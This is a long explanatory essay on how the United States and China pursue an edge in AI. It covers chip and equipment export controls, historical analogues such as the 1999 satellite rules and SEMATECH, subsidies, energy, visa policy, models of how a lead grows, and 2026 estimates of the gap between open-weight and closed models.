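It is also hard to tell how much of China's shortage the controls caused. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database, and China about 15%, though the database covered only a small fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold difference corresponds to one year. But American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so part of the difference would exist without any controls. The measured gap between the two countries' best models is also hard to attribute to the controls.

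The evidence suggests that the controls on chips themselves had a modest effect. They made the best chips scarcer and more expensive in China when demand was rising quickly, and they probably delayed Chinese developers by some months. The case for the equipment controls is more mixed. They have helped keep China from the most advanced production, but they have also created customers for Chinese toolmakers that might otherwise have struggled to find any.

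Changing course may be worse than either a firm ban or open sales. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and said in December that it would allow sales of the H200. Chinese buyers got some of the chips but had reason to expect another ban. To keep China dependent on American chips, an administration has to convince buyers that supply will continue, which is hard after the export controls of 2022.

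### The satellite controls of 1999

The United States has damaged one of its own industries this way before. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress classed commercial satellites as munitions in the defence bill for fiscal 1999, and from March 1999 the State Department licensed their export under the rules for weapons.

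The rules covered sales to allies as well as China, and parts as well as whole satellites. Foreign buyers faced long delays and could not be sure of getting a licence. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began to offer satellites it advertised as free of restricted American parts, so customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. By common industry estimates, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade.

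The controls don't explain the entire fall. The telecoms bust of the early 2000s hurt satellite makers everywhere, and European companies were already strong competitors. But the controls gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American parts, and they didn't stop China from building and exporting communications satellites. Because the policy was written into law, it lasted until Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to ordinary export rules in 2013, while keeping the ban on sales to China.

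The chip provisions have a similar history, since Congress is again using a defence bill after a scandal over one company's dealings with China. But while a buyer in 1999 could get a comparable European satellite instead of an American one, no company outside China today sells AI chips as good as Nvidia's without American technology. Chipmaking equipment is closer to the satellite case, because Dutch and Japanese companies already make machines that compete with American ones. That makes allied agreement much more important for equipment than for chips, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to get it.

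### Rare earths

China can use the same method. Its companies refine around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages stopped some car production in the United States, Europe and Japan.

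In October 2025 China announced a much wider rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The rule closely resembled the American rule on foreign-made products and was based on China's 2020 export control law.

The licences gave Beijing something to trade. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on magnets. That autumn China agreed to suspend its October rule, initially for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. A country that relies on its rival for one critical input may therefore be unable to keep withholding another.

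Rare earths also provide a longer record of how buyers respond to a supply disruption. In 2010, Chinese shipments to Japan all but stopped for about two months during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by financing the Australian mining company Lynas, building stockpiles and finding ways to use less of the metals. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, which made Japan harder to threaten but still left it buying most of its supply from China.

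## Building capacity at home: research, purchasing, factories, energy and people

A country can also pursue an advantage by building up its own research, factories, electricity supply and skilled workforce. This usually takes longer than an export ban, and it costs more public money, which in the United States only Congress can provide.

| Lever | What the administration controls | What needs Congress |
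|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | What agencies buy within their budgets | The size of the budgets |
| Research | Priorities and the choice of projects | Total funding |
| Factories | Which companies get grants, and on what terms | Grant money and tax credits |
| Land and energy | Leases of federal land, environmental reviews, emergency orders to power plants | Large subsidies and changes to environmental law |
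| People | Entry restrictions and how officials apply visa categories | The number of most work visas and green cards |

Much of President Trump's AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), relies on programmes that agencies already have. For example, it recommends using small-business research grants and the Defense Production Act to support drone and robot manufacturing, and two older laws on jobs and regional development to test retraining schemes.

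An administration can stop research more easily than expand it. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, cancelled more than a thousand grants. The administration also asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by only about 3%.

### Chips for missiles and moon landings

In the early 1960s most customers had little reason to buy integrated circuits, which combine several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the first circuits were fairly slow, replaced only a few components and cost many times as much as the separate parts. But missiles and spacecraft needed small parts that used little power.

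The first design of the Apollo guidance computer used 4,100 integrated circuits, according to EEJournal, and the project bought more than 200,000 of one type. Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker, shipped about 100,000 for Apollo in 1964, according to FedTech (2018). In late 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 custom circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer of integrated circuits, the Computer History Museum says.

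The online History of Computer Communications gives yearly figures for American shipments, from which the table below takes alternate years.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | To the federal government | To other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits roughly tripled between 1964 and 1968, while sales to other buyers grew more than 30-fold. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. That can't be right for 1965, at least by value, because the whole government bought 72% that year and the Minuteman missile program bought more than Apollo.

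Chip prices fell steeply, though sources give different starting prices. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* reports that Fairchild's price per circuit for Apollo fell from $120 in December 1961 to $10 in October 1962. It also describes a March 1963 Westinghouse invoice for only 125 circuits at $77.60 each. FedTech quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who puts the price of a chip at $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. These figures probably cover different products and order sizes.

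Government orders most likely brought the commercial market for integrated circuits forward. Kaplan credits the government with creating the demand that made mass production possible, but Texas Instruments and Fairchild had already invented the integrated circuit, and other customers would probably have bought it eventually. Nobody knows how much sooner the market developed, but even a few years could matter in an industry where costs fall as manufacturers gain experience.

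Congress paid for the Minuteman missiles and the Apollo moon landings, but officials and engineers chose to use integrated circuits in both programs. They needed the product themselves and could reject circuits that failed. They also didn't rely on one company. According to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*, the Apollo computer inspired new manufacturers such as Philco, and Westinghouse joined Texas Instruments in making circuits for Minuteman.

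The government could not do the same for AI chips now. In 2025 four American technology companies made capital investments of roughly $400 billion, much of it in data centres, far more than the federal government spent on information technology. Public purchasing is more likely to matter where private demand is still tiny, as it is for quantum computers.

### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had taken much of the world chip market from American ones. In 1987 the US government and 14 American companies set up SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve chip manufacturing. It cost about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department paid just under half. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Texas.

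Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations for why companies would join a research consortium. If companies join to fund research that none would do alone because competitors would benefit too, total research spending should rise. If they join to stop duplicating one another's work, spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argued that only the first reason justifies a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing already have a reason to share.

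They compared research spending at 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six founding members of SEMATECH. They adjusted for each company's age and fixed characteristics, and for industry-wide changes from year to year. Membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or around $300 million a year across the members in the sample. This supports the second explanation. If SEMATECH's work replaced duplicate projects, companies were getting the same knowledge for less money.

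In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang disagree with this interpretation. They call the measured fall small and only marginally significant, and argue that shared research can also lead companies to do more research of their own. In an invented example, two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary work and $30 million on their own design to earn $75 million. Neither would start alone, because the total cost is $90 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million and makes a $15 million profit. Sharing raises their combined research spending from nothing to $120 million, even though neither company's own design helps the other.

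American chipmakers recovered after SEMATECH began, but Irwin and Klenow warn against giving it the credit. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. Their estimates of SEMATECH's effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and Flamm and Wang note that members then contributed more than they had before. This shows that companies valued the consortium, but not whether they could have organised it without public money. By 1999 it had restructured itself as International SEMATECH, and it increasingly helped foreign chipmakers as well as American ones. It later had eight American members and five foreign ones.

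### Korean heavy industry and Chinese ships

Governments have also tried to build entire industries. In 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a drive to expand steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The United States had withdrawn some of its troops from Korea, and Park wanted industries that could supply the army. State-controlled banks gave these industries cheap loans, and the government gave them tax breaks. The drive ended in 1979, the year Park was assassinated.

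In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), the economist Nathan Lane compared the chosen industries with other Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The chosen industries grew faster and became more competitive in export markets, and the gains continued after the support ended. Industries that bought their products, such as users of Korean steel, also benefited. Park chose the industries largely for military reasons, so he is less likely to have simply picked ones that were about to boom.

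Lane's comparison cannot show whether Korea as a whole benefited. Cheap credit for steel may have meant less credit for textiles, which would make the difference between the two industries look larger. Korea was also catching up with foreign producers, so it could sell to large markets abroad and buy proven technology that a leading country would have to develop itself.

China also promoted shipbuilding, as Korea had, and in the 2000s it set out to become the world's largest shipbuilder. Central and local governments gave shipyards cheap land, loans and materials. In *China's Industrial Policy* (2019), Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur estimated that this support was worth about $90 billion between 2006 and 2013. No public record listed the subsidies, so the economists inferred them from how much shipyards built and invested at the prices of the time.

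They estimated that the policy raised China's share of the world market by about 40%, and that most of the extra output came at the expense of shipyards in other countries. But each dollar of support generated only about 18 cents of additional profit for Chinese shipbuilders. Subsidies for opening new shipyards were the least effective, because they attracted many small, inefficient ones that later stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment were more effective, especially when they went to efficient firms.

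Those returns leave out any military value. Shipyards that make merchant ships can also train workers and support suppliers for a navy. China now builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while the United States builds well under 1%. A government that cares mainly about naval power might accept a large financial loss, but it could have had most of the shipyards for less money by not paying for the inefficient ones.

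### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to increase chip production in the United States. It provided $39 billion for factories, about $11 billion for research and a tax credit for 25% of the cost of a chip plant. The Commerce Department chooses who gets the grants, and by January 2025 it had signed final awards worth more than $30 billion. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit to 35% for companies that start building by the end of 2026.

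TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion for three plants in Arizona. The first began mass production in late 2024. But TSMC had announced it in May 2020, more than two years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, so the grant cannot fully explain the plant, even if TSMC was counting on some public support. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion without receiving another grant. Demand for AI chips was growing quickly and the administration was threatening tariffs on imported ones, so it is hard to say how much the Act contributed to the increase.

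In August 2025 the administration used the same Act to buy just under 10% of Intel, which had struggled to keep up with TSMC, for $8.9 billion. Intel was already due to receive all of this money, $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for making secure chips for the military.

The government paid $20.47 a share, less than the market price, and by the end of 2025 the shares were worth much more, but that gain does not itself increase chip production. The deal also removed the construction milestones Intel had to meet to collect its grants, and Intel had already delayed its new plants in Ohio until at least 2030. A supporter could reply that a company short of cash can't build anything, and that the government's backing made Intel a safer investment for others. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion.

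The Act's research money was no safer from a change of administration. In January 2025 the Commerce Department promised up to $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre. That August, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared the agreement invalid and took back control of the money. The law and its funding survived, but Natcast lost its role and its budget.

Other governments subsidise chip plants too. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) describe the fear of a wasteful "subsidy race" that diverts resources to less efficient firms. They add that subsidies can be good for the world if their benefits cross borders, for example when foreign producers learn from the subsidised ones. But a government that wants an advantage has reason to expect less from a subsidy that also benefits foreign producers.

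### Land, permits and electricity

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and new power supplies take years to build. In a 2025 comment on the planned AI Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation urged the administration to create "Special Compute Zones" on federal land, exempt data centres from some environmental reviews and use emergency powers to speed up construction. It also wanted to replace a Biden order on AI infrastructure and drop that order's clean energy requirements.

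In July 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available. The Energy Department then named four of its sites for AI projects, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. None of this needed a new law. But most American data centres stand on private land, where local officials approve construction and state regulators oversee electricity companies. Faster federal permits also don't shorten the wait for gas turbines and large transformers, which can last several years.

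The foundation contrasted China, which added a record 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, with the United States, where electricity generation had barely grown since 2008. In 2025, according to the two governments' figures, China added roughly 540 gigawatts and the United States added 53, its most since 2002.

These figures exaggerate the difference in usable power, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind. A solar farm in China produces only about a seventh of what it would running constantly at full power. Consumption is a better measure. China's electricity use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly three times what all American data centres used in 2023.

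Most of that electricity went to other uses, and cheap power is of limited use for AI without enough chips. For now, chips are the main constraint in China, while electricity is a growing constraint in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that without the chip controls, China might already have taken the lead in AI, because it can power data centres more easily. Nobody can test that claim, but if China's chip supply improves, its electricity will become more valuable.

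The US executive branch can quickly keep existing power plants open, but it can't quickly add new ones. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has repeatedly used emergency orders, each lasting up to 90 days, to stop old coal plants from closing. New plants depend mainly on investors, who want to know that customers will still need the electricity in 20 years. But power plants and lines are a safer investment than equipment that only AI companies want, because other customers can use the electricity if demand for AI falls.

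### Immigrant scientists

Some of the best evidence on lasting capacity comes from the movement of scientists. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish professors, and some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in these émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists.

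The émigrés might have gone to the United States because their fields were already growing there. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, to predict which fields would see a rise in American patenting. They again found a substantial increase, which came mainly from people new to these fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive.

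In 1921 and 1924 the US Congress set quotas that sharply limited immigration from southern and eastern Europe. It mainly targeted poor workers, but Moser and San estimate in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020) that the quotas also deprived the United States of more than 1,000 scientists. They found that patenting fell by roughly two-thirds in the fields where scientists from those regions had worked before the quotas, relative to the fields of other American scientists. The difference lasted into the 1960s.

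Scientists born in the United States also patented less in these fields, so the newcomers had apparently been helping them more than displacing them. As with the émigré chemists, some researchers may have switched between fields, in which case the national gain or loss would be smaller than the measured effect.

A scientist who moves abroad can strengthen research in one country and weaken it in another. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger found that German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals produced less research for decades, while departments with buildings damaged by Allied bombing soon recovered. Losing leading scientists did the most harm, because they had attracted other good researchers.

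### The $100,000 visa fee

Most foreign engineers and scientists who take jobs at American technology companies need a work visa, usually an H-1B. Congress limits new H-1B visas for most employers to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. According to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026), people born in India received 71% of approvals in fiscal 2024, and people born in China about 12%.

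A president can't raise these limits but can make the visas harder to get. On 19 September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B applications. He argued that employers were using the programme to replace American workers with lower-paid foreign ones. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees before the proclamation, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026).

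Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is lawful. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts sided with 20 states and ruled that it was an unlawful tax that Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Trump nevertheless extended the fee on 18 September in a second proclamation, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The extension runs until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). On 30 September a judge in California blocked agencies from enforcing either proclamation because the agencies had not consulted the public first.

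Agencies could fix the problem in the California case by holding a consultation. But if the Massachusetts ruling stands, only Congress can authorise the fee.

The fee's direct effect on AI research has probably been small. Raymond reports that few employers paid it, and that it did not apply to foreign students already in the United States, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. Large outsourcing companies registered 92% fewer workers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). But the administration had also changed the visa lottery to favour better-paid jobs, which would have discouraged the same companies. Employers have long wanted far more H-1B visas than the law allows, so fewer applications from outsourcing companies may change who gets the visas more than how many people get them.

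The fee was one of several attempts to restrict visas. A DC judge stopped the State Department from applying a visa pause to a group of applicants from 75 countries (Law360, *75-Nation Visa Pause Likely Flouts Law, DC Judge Rules*). In another case, a court blocked a rule that set firm limits on how long foreign students could stay, and the administration was still trying to revive the rule in November (Law360, *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule*). A student deciding where to spend the next five years may choose another country even if judges eventually strike down every restriction.

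### Why quick visa rules have slow effects

A US president can restrict visas in a day because immigration law allows the president to suspend the entry of foreigners if he finds it would harm national interests. He has less power to increase immigration. In 2022 the Biden administration clarified how scientists could qualify for the visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit, but it couldn't create more H-1B visas or green cards.

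Changes in immigration policy affect the research workforce slowly because each year's arrivals are a small part of it. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers with 25-year careers. Each year 4,000 retire and 4,000 start, including 1,000 from abroad. If a government stops all foreign entry, the field will be 1% smaller after one year, 10% after ten years and 25% after 25 years.

If the next president reopens entry after four years, the field still has 4,000 fewer researchers than it would have had. The shortage lasts another 21 years, until the missing researchers would have begun to retire. So a policy that lasts one presidential term can reduce a country's research capacity for a generation. The loss would be smaller than this calculation suggests if Americans filled some of the jobs, and larger if the missing researchers would have trained others or drawn them into the field, as the German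 chemists did.

Admitting more people involves the same delay, because a new arrival may need several years to finish a degree, build a research group and train students. If the technology matures within three years, the administration would do better to retain experienced researchers already in the country than to attract more students.

### New capacity or the same activity elsewhere

Governments like to report how much private investment a subsidy attracts, but this can overstate how much it adds. Suppose a government gives $10 billion towards plants that cost $100 billion. It can claim $10 of investment for every dollar it spends. But if companies would have invested $60 billion of that anyway, and another $15 billion of the investment takes engineers and equipment from other plants in the country, the subsidy has added only $25 billion, or $2.50 per dollar.

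The early chip orders do well on this test because in 1962 there was no other market to displace. A tax credit that pays every company the same share of its costs does worse because it also subsidizes plants that companies had already decided to build. The test is harder to apply to TSMC's plants in Arizona. Moving production there from Taiwan may add nothing to the world's chip supply, but it would still help the United States if a war or blockade cut Taiwan off.

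New capacity also has to survive without support. The chip orders and the Korean loans gave companies experience they could use to win other customers. China's subsidies for new shipyards rewarded companies for entering the industry, whether or not they could compete. Governments can reduce the risk of supporting uncompetitive companies by paying for working products or sales abroad instead of the start of construction, though a company that can't raise money may need help before it has anything to sell.

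It is harder to avoid paying for what companies would have done anyway, because only the companies know their plans. The Commerce Department could refuse to fund any plant that a company had announced before applying for a grant, but companies would soon learn to delay their announcements until they had applied.

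## What a technological lead is worth

Chip controls, subsidies and visas can help put a country ahead in AI, but analysts disagree about how much being ahead is worth. Some expect the first country with sufficiently powerful AI to dominate all others. Others expect the country that uses AI most widely to gain the most, even if the best models come from elsewhere. They disagree about the R in E × S × R, which is the relevance of a lead once the technology matures.

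### The case for being first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a technological or other edge large enough to allow "complete world domination". He thought a project's chance of gaining one depended largely on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rivals in earlier technology races were often close together. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If AI made the transition within days, a project four months ahead would finish before its nearest rival began, but if the transition took years, several projects would be going through it at the same time.

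*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a newsletter article, argues that today's language models suggest the slower case, because each generation takes a long time to train.

The idea reached American policy circles largely through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the usual argument that even a small lead might be enough. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, the country with the better systems makes faster progress, so its lead "could only grow over time".

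*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the losers. AGI is AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking. Critics of the idea of decisive advantage point out that building a new weapon takes factories, materials and physical tests as well as intelligence. The leader would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

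The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and for some years afterwards the Soviet Union had no good way to deliver its own. Some senior American officers proposed a preventive war, but no president ordered one, and Eisenhower was appalled by how many people one would kill. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore defines an advantage as decisive only if its holder could stop all rivals from developing stronger technology and might plausibly choose to do so.

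Belief in a decisive advantage can do harm even if the belief is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack first.

### When a small lead grows

A simple model shows what it would take for a lead to grow by itself. Let A be the level of a country's AI, and let progress depend on that level:

**increase in A per month = c × A^φ**

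The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly AI helps to improve AI, and c covers everything else, such as the supply of chips. Percentage growth slows as A rises if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is exactly 1, and speeds up if φ is above 1, even without extra people or chips.

If two countries have the same c and φ and one is three months ahead, the follower reaches every level of capability three months after the leader, whatever φ is. The lead in months stays constant, but the difference in capability changes. With φ at 0.5 and both countries starting from nothing, the leader's AI is 56% better when the follower has been working for one year, but only 10% better when the follower has been working for five.

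When φ is 2, the same three-month lead becomes more valuable over time. Suppose each country's monthly growth rate is its level divided by 24. The follower starts at level 1 and initially grows by about 4% a month, while the leader starts at 1.14 and initially grows by about 5%. The table's second column shows how far ahead the leader gets.

In the other two columns, the follower also copies the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month on top of the follower's own progress.

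| Month | Leader's margin, no copying | Follower copies 10% of the gap a month | Follower copies 30% of the gap a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 12 | 33% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 18 | 100% | 14% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 300% | 32% | Under 1% |

If the leader's level is L, the follower's is F, and the follower copies a share s of the gap each month, then the leader grows at a monthly rate of L/24 and the follower at F/24 + s(L − F)/F. The leader's rate minus the follower's is (L − F) × (1/24 − s/F), so the percentage gap narrows as long as s exceeds F/24, the follower's own monthly growth rate. With 10% copying, the gap narrows for about a year, until the follower's own growth reaches 10% a month, and then it widens.

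In this model, a small lead therefore grows in percentage terms only if φ is above 1 and rivals copy slowly. If the follower also has fewer chips, its c is lower and it falls further behind in months as well. The model breaks down in month 21, when the leader's level becomes infinite. In reality, shortages of chips, electricity or data would slow progress before then.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) finds the same three growth patterns in a much richer model, where several feedback loops together play the role of φ. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. AI wasn't yet past the threshold in September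 2026, but they found that the effect had been getting stronger and did not rule out crossing it soon.

A rival's speed can also depend on its competitors' progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models actors that improve their own AI and also benefit from one another's work. In its global competition scenario, the time between AGI and superintelligence is about a quarter shorter than when a few closed laboratories compete, although the parameters are illustrative.

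### The case for wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them through the whole economy. He looks at which countries trained enough ordinary engineers and mechanics to use new technology outside the newest industries, whereas many accounts of the industrial revolutions focus on who dominated those industries.

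France had better scientific schools than Britain in the early nineteenth century, but Britain had more people who could build, adapt and repair machinery. Later in the century Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding gives much of the credit to American machine tools, which spread across many industries, and to colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster through the American economy than through Japan's, helped by American universities that trained far more software engineers.

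Adoption can be slow. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, quote Ding's observation that electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing productivity. Factories had to change their layout, and workers had to learn new skills. Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue that AI policy should focus on speeding up adoption, because theft, migration and open publication will erode any lead in invention.

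Differences in adoption speed can easily outweigh a short lead in invention. Suppose one country gets each new kind of model three months before another, but its companies take three years on average to reorganise around it, while the other country's take two. The second country will be making good use of the model nine months earlier.

Ding's evidence comes from only three periods, and the winners had other advantages, such as the United States' huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. If AI agents can do much of the engineering needed to adopt AI, a shortage of engineers will matter less, and the country with the best agents might also adopt AI fastest.

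### Copying weapons and reorganising armies

Military history offers a more direct test of how long a lead lasts. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of reorganisation. Britain built the first ones, but its navy mainly used them to support battleships, and by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had developed better ways to fight with them. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but, in Horowitz's view, required less reorganisation.

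When an innovation requires deep reorganisation, the first country to reorganise can keep its lead for longer, because rivals can't catch up just by buying the equipment. But that country may not be the inventor. Horowitz applied this argument to AI in a 2018 article and expected leads to be short in military uses that build on commercial AI, which many armies could obtain, and longer in uses with no civilian market.

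In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons has become harder. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships by 1910. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 did not follow until 2017 and had weaker engines, even though Chinese spies had obtained a great deal of American aircraft data. They attribute the longer delay to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together exists only in the experience of engineering teams.

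China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted Chinese engines, so complexity delayed it without stopping it.

A trained AI model is complex too, but a thief can use it without understanding it, because the whole product is a file of weights that will run on any suitable computers. According to Schneider and Mittelsteadt, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that his company could not stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. They contrast AI with aerospace and combustion-engine cars, where Chinese companies struggled to compete despite generous state support.

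Someone who stole a model would still have too few chips to run many copies, and would lack the team already training the next model. The machines that make advanced chips are harder to copy than models because, as with the F-22, having the parts is far from having a working production line. A lead in chipmaking equipment is therefore likely to last longer than a lead in models.

### How large the gaps were in late 2026

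*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety rules. Abiri writes that supporters of deregulation expect a lead to last because frontier AI needs enormous investment, export controls hold rivals back and customers find it costly to switch. He replies that cheaper training, open publication and researchers who change jobs spread new methods quickly. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

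His figures stop close to when the gap was smallest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, dates that low point to around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Most later estimates compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, these estimates also roughly measure the gap between the two countries.

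Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking ability, as did the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

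| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (United States) | General ability | 177 days |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Results also differ on which abilities show the larger gap. The open model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, rated it roughly equal to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026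 in hacking, so it was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking.

All these figures compare public releases. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a laboratory finishes a model two months before releasing it and its Chinese rival releases immediately, a three-month gap between releases means a five-month gap between finished models. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, which would make the actual gap smaller.

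Rivals soon match any particular model, as Abiri says, but by then the leaders usually have better ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap between open-weight and closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four in the first part of 2026. Raschka's figure for December 2026, which uses a different index, is also about three months. Closed models improved greatly over that time, and open-weight models kept pace but did not catch up.

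### What a few months can buy

A lead of a few months can be valuable if the leader has urgent work to do in that time. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in April 2026, it let trusted defenders use the model to look for software flaws. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). About five months later GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had similar hacking abilities. AISI calls this kind of gap preparation time, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or reliably keep its safeguards in place once people have downloaded it.

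Finding a flaw only helps if users install the fix before someone attacks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, after the developers published the fixes but before users received them. A five-month lead is therefore worth more to an organisation that updates its software in a week than to a hospital that takes a year.

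A few months' lead usually matters less in business. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes a market in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models sharply cut the cost of tasks that AI can already do. A company working on the hardest problems will pay for the newest model, but one that wants to sort invoices can wait and will probably save money.

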